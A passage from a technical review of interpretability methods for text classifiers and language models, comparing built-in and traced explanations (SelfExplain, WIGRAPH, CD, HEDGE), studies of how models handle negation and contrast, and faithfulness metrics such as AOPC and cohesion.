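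In a more direct test, removing the top local phrase from each of 50 sentences lowered SelfExplain's accuracy by about 14%. This suggests that the local layer often finds phrases that matter, but some of the drop may come from damaging the sentence. Removing random phrases of the same length would show how much. Fourteen graduate students also rated SelfExplain's explanations as easier to understand and better justified than those of two older methods.

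### A graph of word pairs

*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents WIGRAPH, a layer designed to make a classifier explicitly use interactions between pairs of words. WIGRAPH acts early in the network, directly after the layer that turns words into vectors, while HINT and SelfExplain produce most of their explanations late in the network.

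WIGRAPH learns one graph for the whole vocabulary, with a probability for each possible link between two words. In a given text, it adds an average of the linked words' vectors to each word:

$$e_i = x_i + \sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j\Bigr)$$

$x_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of words linked to it, and $\sigma$ is an activation function similar to ReLU. The new vectors pass through the rest of the classifier as usual. During training, a penalty on links encourages the layer to keep only useful ones. The explanation is the list of links with the highest probabilities.

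If "not" and "good" are linked, the vector for "good" includes information from "not" before the first ordinary layer. But the link is the same in every text and has no direction. It connects the two words in "not good" and also in "good, not dull", where "not" applies to "dull". The layer only adds vectors, so later layers would have to reverse the sentiment of "good", and the graph can't show whether they do.

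The number of possible links is another difficulty. For an LSTM on SST-2, the vocabulary of 16,190 words forms about 131 million pairs. Even if each of the 6,920 training sentences had 50 words, they would contain at most 8.5 million of these pairs, so most links have no training examples.

Sekhon and colleagues report that WIGRAPH raised accuracy on SST-2 from 83.7% to 86.2% for an LSTM and from 92.2% to 92.6% for BERT. However, these figures come from whichever of two WIGRAPH versions did better for each classifier and dataset. The simpler version, which they recommend for most uses, reached 91.5% with BERT on SST-2, below the ordinary classifier's 92.2%.

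The WIGRAPH paper's main evidence on explanation quality is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the predicted label's probability when someone removes the top-scored words. The paper uses LIME to explain classifiers with and without WIGRAPH. With WIGRAPH, AOPC on SST-2 rose from 17.0 to 22.3 percentage points for the LSTM and from 44.0 to 44.6 for BERT. These scores are for LIME's lists of words, not the graph. A higher AOPC could mean that LIME's explanation is more faithful or that the new classifier depends more heavily on a few words.

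Sekhon and colleagues also tested the graph by comparing predictions that used only the top-ranked links with predictions that used no links. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points for every classifier and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, it was 89.0% with the top links, 89.2% with none, and 91.5% with the full graph. The full graph therefore affects predictions, but apparently not through the top-ranked links that a user would see first.

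### Traced and built-in explanations compared

An explanation can therefore be built into the classifier and still be unfaithful. The table shows how much the classifier's accuracy depends on the part that each built-in explanation displays. SelfExplain's result follows from its design, because the label never passes through the explanation layers.

| Classifier and dataset | Part of the explanation | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
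|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, IMDB | Exchange between sentences by topic | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| HINT, Guardian | Exchange between sentences by topic | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| SelfExplain with RoBERTa, SST-2 | Local and global layers, removed after training | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| WIGRAPH with BERT, SST-2 | Top-ranked word links | 89.0% | 89.2% |

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions change. But if the classifier works about as well without the displayed part, that part can't be the main reason for its predictions. The n-gram encoder of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, has a better design in this respect because it builds representations of longer phrases from those of shorter ones. However, a phrase's label could still differ from the way later layers use the phrase.

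Built-in explanations also don't work for an existing classifier, which people have to trace or treat as a black box. Tracing leaves the classifier unchanged, but different methods can give different accounts of the same prediction. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard methods disagree about which parts of a language model matter most, especially in the feed-forward layers. They warn that gradient-based methods, which include attention attribution, need little computation but can miss parts that cause the output. Interventions like path patching are more reliable but need a separate run for every part.

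Arora and colleagues' own method directly learns a ranking of attention heads, neurons and similar components. At each training step it chooses a random number $k$, largely keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components, and replaces most of the activity in the others with activations from a different input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original output. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. The score measures how well the highest-ranked components preserve the model's preference for the original answer, which is very close to what the method optimises. Someone would still have to work out which words those components combine.

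## What the explanations show about negation and contrast

Reviewers can reverse the sentiment of their words with a negator, as in "not bad", with other phrasing, as in "used to be my favorite" or "a waste of good performance", or with a contrasting clause, as in "the cast is superb, but the plot is dull". The best evidence on how classifiers handle these cases is about negators, because researchers can find examples with a short word list.

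### Negators

Murdoch and colleagues used CD to test whether an LSTM had learned negation. The LSTM classified SST reviews with 87.2% accuracy. SST's parse trees divide each phrase into two parts, such as "isn't" and "a bad film". The researchers searched the training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words in which the left part had a negator in its first two words and the right part was positive or negative. Their negators were "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". Because the sentiment labels are noisy, the researchers also accepted phrases whose right part only contained something positive or negative, provided the phrase as a whole was not neutral.

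The human label for the whole phrase determined its group. "Isn't a bad film" counted as positive negation and "isn't very interesting" as negative negation. For each phrase they calculated an interaction:

$$I = \text{CD}(\text{whole phrase}) - \text{CD}(\text{negator}) - \text{CD}(\text{negated part})$$

Suppose that positive scores favour the label "positive", and that "isn't" scores −0.5, "a bad film" −2.0 and "isn't a bad film" +0.8. The interaction is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of its parts, which is 0.8 − (−0.5) − (−2.0) = 3.3. If "very interesting" scores +1.5 and "isn't very interesting" scores −1.2, the interaction is −1.2 − (−0.5) − 1.5 = −2.2. An LSTM that has learned negation should produce positive interactions for negated negative phrases and negative interactions for negated positive phrases.

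CD clearly separated the two groups. Their scores lay near opposite ends of the range of interactions that Murdoch and colleagues found in all phrases of fewer than five words, so negation was among the strongest effects in short phrases. Leave-one-out was the only other method they tested that can score such interactions, and its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues took this to mean that leave-one-out misses many negations. They plotted the comparison but gave no number for the separation.

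The formula doesn't suit leave-one-out because, as classifier A showed, subtracting two occlusion scores from a third gives the interaction the wrong sign. But a wrong sign would only swap the two groups, so the overlap must have another cause.

Subtracting the negator's own score is important because negators often count as negative words by themselves. Singh and colleagues listed the phrases that ACD scored highest for their LSTM, and "nowhere" was among the most negative single words. If an LSTM only treated negators as mildly negative, as classifier B does with "not", the interactions would be close to zero. The CD result is good evidence that the LSTM does more than this.

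The separation between the two groups is weaker evidence that the LSTM reverses sentiment. Suppose "not" merely cancels whatever follows it, so that "isn't very interesting" scores −0.5, the same as "isn't" alone. The interaction is then −0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.5, still strongly negative. Cancelling the −2.0 of "a bad film" would likewise give an interaction of +2.0. The two groups would therefore separate whether the LSTM cancels sentiment or reverses it, and only the scores of the whole phrases can distinguish the two. The difference matters for phrases like "not terrible", which Socher and colleagues pointed out is not the same as praise.

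### Reversal without a negator

No word list covers phrases like "used to be my favorite", so Murdoch and colleagues searched for them with a second classifier, a logistic regression on Yelp reviews that gives a weight to each short sequence of words. They looked for phrases of up to five words that scored above 1.5 in absolute value and contained a part with a strong score of the opposite sign. In "used to be my favorite", the part with the opposite sign is "favorite", whose weight is in the 93rd percentile.

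They then scored the dissenting parts with five methods. The four older methods produced nearly identical distributions of scores for positive and negative parts, so the score they gave each part depended mostly on the phrase around it. CD produced clearly different distributions.

That is a fault only if the scores are meant to be independent of context. The reference scores also came from a different classifier, a logistic regression with an error rate of 5.7%. The LSTM's error rate was 4.6%, so the two must have agreed on most reviews, but they could have reached the same labels in different ways.

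Apart from this search, the evidence consists of individual examples. In "a waste of good performance", CD highlights only "waste of", while HEDGE also includes "good". Jin and colleagues used SCD to extract "kill the suspense" as a pattern that a classifier treats as negative.

The wrong word can also determine the sentiment a model assigns to a phrase. In the misclassified "bravura" review, Chen and colleagues found that "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive. Much as in "waste of good", a noun phrase changes the value of what follows. People understand that the emptiness spoils the bravura, but the LSTM apparently gave more weight to the praise.

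### Clauses that disagree

Contrast between clauses is common enough to affect a classifier's overall accuracy. According to *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020), 210 of the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, or about 12%, have the form "A but B". The usual rule, given in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), is that the clause after "but" generally determines the sentiment of the sentence. In "you can taste it, but there's no fizz", the complaint about the fizz makes the sentence negative.

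To test contrast without relying on the word "but", Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for reviews containing a phrase that people had labelled with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The phrase had to be between one third and two thirds of the text. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and praises her acting, then continues "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Of the five methods, only CD scored the opening as positive.

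To measure the difference over all such reviews, they compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases using the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest amount, over all cut-off scores, by which the share of negative phrases below the cut-off exceeds the share of positive phrases below it. It is 1 if every negative phrase scores lower than every positive phrase.

| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
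|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient times word vector | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Cell decomposition, a 2017 method that divides an LSTM's output among its words, tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. With a cut-off at zero, its separation could be at most 0.13, so its separation of 0.33 must come from a different cut-off. Part of the problem is that all its scores are shifted towards the negative, but even with the best cut-off it separates the phrases far less well than contextual decomposition (CD).

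The ranking is quite different from that for single words on SST, where integrated gradients came a close second to CD and the simple gradient method came last. A method that scores words sensibly may therefore do badly on clauses. Adding up word scores doesn't always lead to a poor result, since the gradient method also adds them up and comes second here.

The test assumes that the LSTM classifies each phrase as people do. It also uses phrases that oppose the review's human label, although the aim was to find text that opposes the LSTM's prediction. The label and the prediction differ for the roughly 13% of reviews that the LSTM gets wrong. Because of these problems, even a perfect explanation of this LSTM might not score 1. They affect all five methods equally, so they don't explain CD's lead.

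### Three diagrams of single sentences

Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare BERT with an LSTM on a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and its diagram isolates "not a bad" as a positive phrase at the first split. The LSTM labelled the review negative, and its diagram shows "bad" pushing towards that label. Chen and colleagues found the same difference for "never fails" in another positive review, and concluded that in both cases BERT had captured an interaction that the LSTM missed.

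The conclusion about BERT is reasonable, but the one about the LSTM is less secure because HEDGE tends to separate words early when their combination counts against the predicted label. The LSTM predicted "negative", so HEDGE could separate "not" and "bad" early even if the LSTM had combined them correctly and other words had outweighed the result. Comparing the LSTM's output for "bad" alone with its output for "not a bad" alone would help show whether it had combined them correctly.

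LSTMs can learn negated phrases such as "not bad". Murdoch and colleagues used CD to compute a vector for each two-word interaction, averaged over the training and validation sentences, and looked for the most similar vectors. The phrases closest to "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". Chen and colleagues' LSTM was somewhat less accurate than theirs and may have learned negation less well.

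In the ACD diagram discussed earlier, an LSTM wrongly let "a great ensemble cast" outweigh the complaint that follows it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had learned a positive interaction between the phrases, but the diagram is also consistent with no interaction. If the phrases scored +2.0 and −1.2 and didn't interact, their joint score would still be +0.8. The mistake might then be that the LSTM failed to learn an interaction, since a reader knows that praise for the cast matters little once the sentence says the cast couldn't save the film. Subtracting the two phrase scores from the joint score would show which explanation is right.

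Jin and colleagues used SOC to explain BERT's predictions by colouring the phrases in a parse tree. In a sentence that BERT labelled negative, the phrase "a breath of fresh air" was coloured as positive. For another negative sentence, with two clauses joined by "but", they compared SOC, SCD, CD and GradSHAP, a method that scores words using gradients. They report that only SOC and SCD captured the contrast. The clause boundaries came from the parser, so the tree gives no evidence that BERT groups the words into those clauses. The colours do come from BERT, but the judgement that they are right rests on a human reading of the sentence.

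### From one phrase to a rule

A diagram of "not a bad" can show that a classifier's output for the three words together differs from what their separate scores would suggest, but not that the classifier has a general rule for negation. A CNN with filters three words wide could store "not a bad" as a single pattern and still mishandle "not a tedious". A general rule should work for rare words as well as common ones, and it should affect only the words that the negator applies to.

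The similar vectors for "not bad", "never dull" and "n't drag" are the best sign in the early work that a model learned a rule for negation. They suggest that the LSTM handled different negators and different negative words in much the same way. But Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and the phrases came from a set of sentences that included the training data.

A more direct approach is to write many sentences that differ only in the words that fill certain slots. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that generates such tests. One template, "I [negator] [positive verb] the [thing]", yields sentences like "I don't like the seat". A commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of them. A failure rate like this is much better evidence about a general ability than any one diagram, although it doesn't explain the failures. The two approaches work well together,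 because a template can produce failures and an explanation method can then show which combinations of words went wrong.

Retraining the same kind of classifier can also change the results. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, studied "A but B" sentences and found that comparisons between models were meaningful only after averaging over far more training runs than researchers usually reported. With enough runs, a method for building the "but" rule into a classifier was ineffective, while ELMo's word vectors significantly improved results. The 210 "A but B" sentences in SST-2 are a small sample, and each one changes the accuracy by about half a percentage point. A diagram of how one LSTM handles "but" may therefore not apply to another LSTM trained on the same data.

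### How language models represent "not Y"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models handle negation internally. It describes two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In suppression, the model makes all animals more likely and then makes amphibians less likely. In construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which makes suitable answers such as "dog" more likely.

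The researchers wrote or generated 162 questions and put each into four templates, giving 648 pairs of prompts with and without negation. Each prompt in a pair has its own correct answer, and a model is right if it scores that answer higher than the other one. They tested six models with about 7 billion parameters that had not been further trained as assistants. The last column of the table shows accuracy when the researchers stopped the final position in the prompt from using information from other words in the later layers, except the meaningless first token.

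| Model | Without negation | With negation | With negation, later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The models do respond to "not", but usually too weakly to change the answer. Adding the negator shifted the scores towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, even though accuracy was only about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. The improvement in the last column suggests that attention in the later layers favours words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", which counteracts the negation. The researchers chose the starting layer that gave the best accuracy on these same prompts, so the improvement is probably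 somewhat overstated.

Zhou and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 and Mistral in more detail to decide between construction and suppression. In Llama, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated word within the first few layers. Blocking attention around layer 14 of 32 sharply reduces accuracy, so those layers matter for negation. The researchers translated the output of this attention into the words it makes more or less likely, and found that it promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

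Zhou and colleagues had another language model check the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. It found at least one word that expressed "not Y" in more than 80% of examples. It also found words related to Y among the most suppressed words in more than 30% of examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct "not Y" and suppress Y, but rely more on construction.

The 80% figure comes from a generous test, since any one of 90 words could count as a match. Running the same test on prompts without the negator would show how many matches are due to chance. The researchers also tried to trace construction into later layers, and found readable components that promoted the right concepts in eight of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected. They studied only explicit negators like "not", leaving out words like "unhappy" and "seldom".

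Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, which used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They made 105,048 negated examples from six benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Eight models repeated their original answer after the negation in 37% to 71% of cases where that answer had been correct. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to small models. Some of the questions are odd enough that a model might take the negator for a mistake, which would inflate these figures.

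In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifted the vector at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for very different questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than any diagram of a single sentence, because the shift was averaged over many examples and subtracting it changed the model's answers.

The mechanism isn't reliable, though. Some attention heads reduced support for the original answer, others kept the answer in the right category, and some neurons promoted a default alternative, such as "Paris" for capital cities. This default was much the same whichever answer the question ruled out. If it was also the original answer, the model was especially likely to repeat it. The share of one head's attention given to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% without negation to 8.6% with it when the model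 succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model failed.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. "Not gas" has obvious counterparts in "solid" and "liquid", while "not Madrid" could be almost any city, so a model has less to construct. Some of what Zhou and colleagues call construction may also be a default alternative that the model promotes whatever concept is negated. "America" after "not in Asia" would fit either explanation. Changing the negated concept and checking whether the promoted words change with it, as Yoon and colleagues did, is a good way to distinguish the two.

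"Not bad" is probably closer to "not gas", because "bad" has a familiar opposite. But neither study tested sentiment, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled reviews could have learned negation differently from a model that completes sentences.

### Scope, double negation and contrast in controlled tests

A negator applies only to part of a sentence, called its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) showed two language models ten examples, then asked them to mark the scope in 1,078 sentences from reviews. The table gives the models' accuracy for different forms of answer, along with that of simple baselines that need no understanding of negation.

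| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negator | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3's accuracy at identifying the scope of negation ranges from 0% to 76% depending on the format, whereas a model that could identify the scope should do so in any format. The lowest scores may reflect trouble with counting tokens more than trouble with negation. Both models are small, and GPT-J dates from 2021. Marking the scope is also a different skill from using it, since most people understand "not" but can't bracket its scope correctly.

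Classifiers do much better on tests that only require the right conclusion. ScoNe-NLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another when the text contains no negator, one or two, inside or outside the part that matters. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) trained two older classifiers on the ScoNe-NLI training set and found that they can learn to tell these cases apart. BERT-large scored 97.5% and RoBERTa-large 99.5% when the text had two negators that both mattered, and 98.5% and 99.5% when only one of the two mattered.

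High accuracy after training on negated examples doesn't prove that a model learned a general rule for negation. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions in the ordinary way and raised the share of changed answers on similar questions from 58% to 97%. But the model had largely learned to give the same few alternatives. On questions where the alternative it gave most often was the original answer, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

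The form of the negator can also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models had very different accuracy depending on whether a statement was negated with a prefix or with the word "not", even when the meaning was the same. It cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

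For contrast between clauses, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used "so" and "yet" and asked models to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The right answer depends on the connecting word, on whether the first clause describes something good or bad, and on whether it contains "not":

| First clause | "so she was … to join the team" | "yet she was … to join the team" |
|---|---|---|
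| "She breaks rules" | unable | able |
| "She did not break rules" | able | unable |

No single word determines the answer, so a model that only adds up word scores can't solve the task. Llama 3 8B reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 7B reached 0.80, both without examples in the prompt. The test set had only 30 sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The researchers then replaced the activations at "so" or "yet" with those from the opposite sentence. In Llama, this could change the answer in the early and middle layers but not in the later ones. By then, the information had apparently moved to the end of the prompt, where the decision flipped at around layer 15. They also calculated Shapley values for each word. "So" pushed towards "able" after a positive verb and towards "unable" after a negative one, while "yet" did the opposite. Comparing matched sentences reveals this dependence,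 which a Shapley value for "yet" in one sentence would hide.

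## Tests of whether an explanation is true to the model

No one knows which word groups BERT actually uses to make a prediction, so if a HEDGE diagram groups "not a bad" and colours it positive, there is no correct list to check it against. Human judgement can't replace such a list, because models often ignore things that people would consider essential. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then gave it the passages and answer options without the questions. It kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers might give the question almost no importance, which would look absurd to a reader.

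Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They use the explanation to choose some words, change those words, and measure how the classifier's output responds.

### Removing words and shuffling spans

The most common measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\bigr]$$

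Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is text $i$ with the highest-scoring $k$% of its words removed. If deletion lowers a review's probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40, that review contributes 0.50. A higher value is better. Despite its name, this version measures one point on a curve instead of an area. Other researchers average over a series of removals, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

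A second measure, which Chen and colleagues call log-odds, compares the logarithms of the probabilities and replaces the top $r$% of words with padding tokens:

$$\text{Log-odds}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl[\log q_i(r) - \log q_i(0)\bigr]$$

Here $q_i(r)$ is the probability of the predicted label for text $i$ after the padding, and $q_i(0)$ is its probability for the full text. Lower scores are better, and the same fall from 0.90 to 0.40 gives −0.81. Despite its name, this log-odds score compares two probabilities of the same label, unlike the log-odds between two labels described earlier. It also gives much more weight than AOPC to changes in probabilities near zero. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 0.09 to the sum in AOPC but −2.3 to the sum in log-odds, so a few extreme reviews can dominate the average.

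Both measures can detect whether the top-scored words matter to the prediction, but not whether an explanation leaves out an interaction. In both of the invented classifiers, the Shapley values were +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". In classifier A, deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.10, while deleting "good" lowers it only to 0.60. The explanation therefore ranks the best word to delete first and scores 0.80, although it hides the fact that "not" reverses the effect of "good". In classifier B, where the two values are a complete explanation, deleting "not" gives a score of only 0.45.

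Chen and colleagues designed the cohesion score to test phrases. They take the span with the highest importance score, remove its words, and put them back one at a time at random positions in the rest of the text. They do this $Q = 100$ times per text and average the fall in probability:

$$\text{Cohesion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\bigl[p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \bar{x}_i^{(q)})\bigr]$$

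where $\bar{x}_i^{(q)}$ is the $q$th shuffled version. If BERT treats "not a bad" as a unit, scattering its words should make "positive" less likely.

The cohesion score can detect that a classifier depends on the order of the words in a span, but words can interact regardless of their order. If classifier A responded to "not" and "good" wherever they occurred, their interaction would still be 0.7, but their cohesion score would be zero. The score also gives an advantage to methods that favour long spans, because moving eight words disturbs a review more than moving two. Comparing each span with a random span of the same length would have controlled for this.

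### HEDGE's test of single words

The table shows Chen and colleagues' main results on SST, with 20% of the words removed. The Shapley values come from 100 samples.

| Method | LSTM, AOPC | CNN, AOPC | BERT, AOPC | BERT, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | −0.723 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | −0.186 |
| Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | −0.836 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | −0.862 |

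HEDGE comes first in every column and also came first for all three classifiers on longer reviews from IMDB. Most of its leads are small. On BERT and SST it beats leave-one-out by 0.015, and Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out does better when they remove a smaller share of the words.

These results support HEDGE's scoring formula but provide no evidence about its phrases or its tree. For this test, Chen and colleagues took only the single words at the bottom level and ranked them by importance score. A word's importance score is the classifier's output for that word alone, so it doesn't depend on how HEDGE cut the text. A version of HEDGE that made its cuts at random would get the same AOPC. With one run of the classifier per word, the formula picks words about as well as an estimate of Shapley values that needs far more computation.

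The cohesion score is therefore the only automatic test of HEDGE's phrases. On the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. The score uses only the top-scoring span in each text, so it doesn't test the rest of the hierarchy.

### Removing groups

Ju and colleagues tested their hierarchies with a more relevant version of AOPC. They rank all the groups in a hierarchy by score and remove them in order up to a word limit, skipping any group that would exceed it. If the limit is four words and the top group has three, they can only remove a single word after it. The table gives AOPC in percentage points for BERT, with a limit of 20% of the words.

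| Method | SST-2, padded | SST-2, deleted | MNLI, padded | MNLI, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 43.3 | 42.0 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| LIME | 56.6 | 55.8 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| ACD | 38.3 | 39.0 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| HEDGE | 46.7 | 44.1 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Hierarchy from leave-one-out | 59.0 | 56.3 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| Hierarchy from LIME | 62.4 | 61.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

Adding a hierarchy helps both scoring methods, especially leave-one-out. This makes sense for repetitive reviews, where leave-one-out can give "dull" and "lifeless" low scores separately but a high score as a pair. The test then removes them together. As in the earlier test of the connecting rule, the comparison somewhat favors the hierarchies because they have many more candidates to choose from. Still, it is the best evidence from these papers that group scores contain information that word scores lack.

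However, ordinary LIME, which scores only single words, beats both ACD and HEDGE by at least eight points in every column, so having a hierarchy is not an advantage in itself.

### The same test with different results

Three papers measured AOPC for BERT on SST-2 after deleting 20% of the words. In percentage points, they found:

| | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues, *Logic Traps* | Ju and colleagues, hierarchy paper |
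|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 46.4 | 54.1 | 42.0 |
| HEDGE | 47.9 | 46.6 | 44.1 |
| LIME | 13.4 | not tested | 55.8 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 92.4% | 86.4% | 91.7% |

HEDGE's score is fairly stable across the papers, but its rank varies. It leads leave-one-out by about two points in two of the papers and trails it by 7.5 points in *Logic Traps*, where the classifier was less accurate. A 1.5-point lead on one trained copy of BERT is therefore weak evidence that HEDGE is better.

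The gap for LIME is much larger, at 42 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIME can't fully explain a network as deep as BERT, but the hierarchy paper also used BERT, and LIME was the best of the word-scoring methods there. The classifier and the choice of reviews probably don't explain the gap, because the classifiers had similar accuracy and leave-one-out differed by only 4.4 points.

The cause is more likely to lie in how each group ran LIME. Ju and colleagues used its official code with 2,000 damaged copies per text and averaged three runs. Chen and colleagues don't give their settings. Too few copies would make LIME's scores noisy, but then LIME should also have done badly on their LSTM and CNN, where it did well. The cause could also be an error specific to BERT, such as a mismatch between LIME's words and BERT's word pieces. The two papers don't give enough information to identify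 the cause, so it would be wrong to count 13.4 as evidence that HEDGE is better. The same caution applies to the similar figure for LIME on BERT and IMDB, 6.0.

The cohesion scores disagree as well. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of HEDGE and compared it with their interaction trees on SST-2:

| Classifier | HEDGE, original paper | HEDGE, reimplemented | Zhang and colleagues' trees |
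|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.124 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| CNN | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| LSTM | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

HEDGE's score fell for two classifiers and rose for the third, so a simple difference in scale can't explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues trained their own classifiers, and their LSTM had two layers instead of one. They also chose the span with the highest Shapley value, whereas Chen and colleagues chose the span that produced the highest classifier output when shown alone. This difference in selection could change which spans the test shuffles and how long they are, but neither paper reports the lengths. For BERT, the trees' lead of 0.004 is much smaller than the difference of 0.091 between the two versions of HEDGE, but the leads for the CNN and the LSTM are more convincing.

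### Functions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues compared tree-building methods on 2,048 logical functions for which the correct answers are known. A row of eleven inputs can be divided into consecutive groups in exactly 1,024 ways, so the functions presumably cover each way twice, once with AND groups and once with OR groups.

The share of true groups that each method recovered came up earlier. The F1 score also takes account of the false groups in each tree:

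| Method | AND groups | OR groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 45.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| HEDGE | 46.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| Merging by absolute Shapley interaction | 29.8 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Random trees | – | – | 13.2 |

A score of 45 is close to the maximum, though it looks poor. A tree that joins two groups at a time always has ten groups for eleven inputs, counting the group of all eleven, while the function may have only four. Even if the tree contains all four, its six other groups lower its F1 to 57. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the AND groups but scored only 46.0, so 46 must be roughly the maximum.

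HEDGE's zero comes from the negative interactions inside OR groups. Take the function ($a_1$ OR $a_2$) AND ($a_3$ OR $a_4$), with all four inputs on. The possible first cuts have these values:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 \mid a_2a_3a_4: &\quad 1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0\\
a_1a_2 \mid a_3a_4: &\quad 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1\\
a_1a_2a_3 \mid a_4: &\quad 1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The correct cut is in the middle, but HEDGE cuts where the value is lowest, so it splits one of the true groups. If it separates $a_1$ first, the value of the next cut, averaged over whether $a_1$ is visible, is +0.5 after $a_2$ and −0.5 after $a_3$. HEDGE therefore separates $a_3$ from $a_4$ too, and the only pair left in its tree is $a_2a_3$, which is not one of the true groups. In a review, HEDGE can likewise split words that repeat each other's meaning, such as "dull" and "lifeless".

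The test is also limited because it checks which inputs a method groups but not the scores the method gives them, and because all the true groups seem to consist of neighbouring inputs. In addition, a logical function has a proper output for every combination of inputs, while a text classifier has learned only from whole texts.

### Text unlike the training data

Deleting words from a review can leave something like "a of performance". The probability may then fall because the classifier has lost important evidence or because it handles broken text badly.

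Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the objection more precisely. They argue that removing words undoubtedly causes the change in a given trained classifier's output, but that the classifier never learned how to respond to what is left, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights and training settings. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Every importance score then depends on the output for the mask token, which is largely accidental, whereas people expect a score to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

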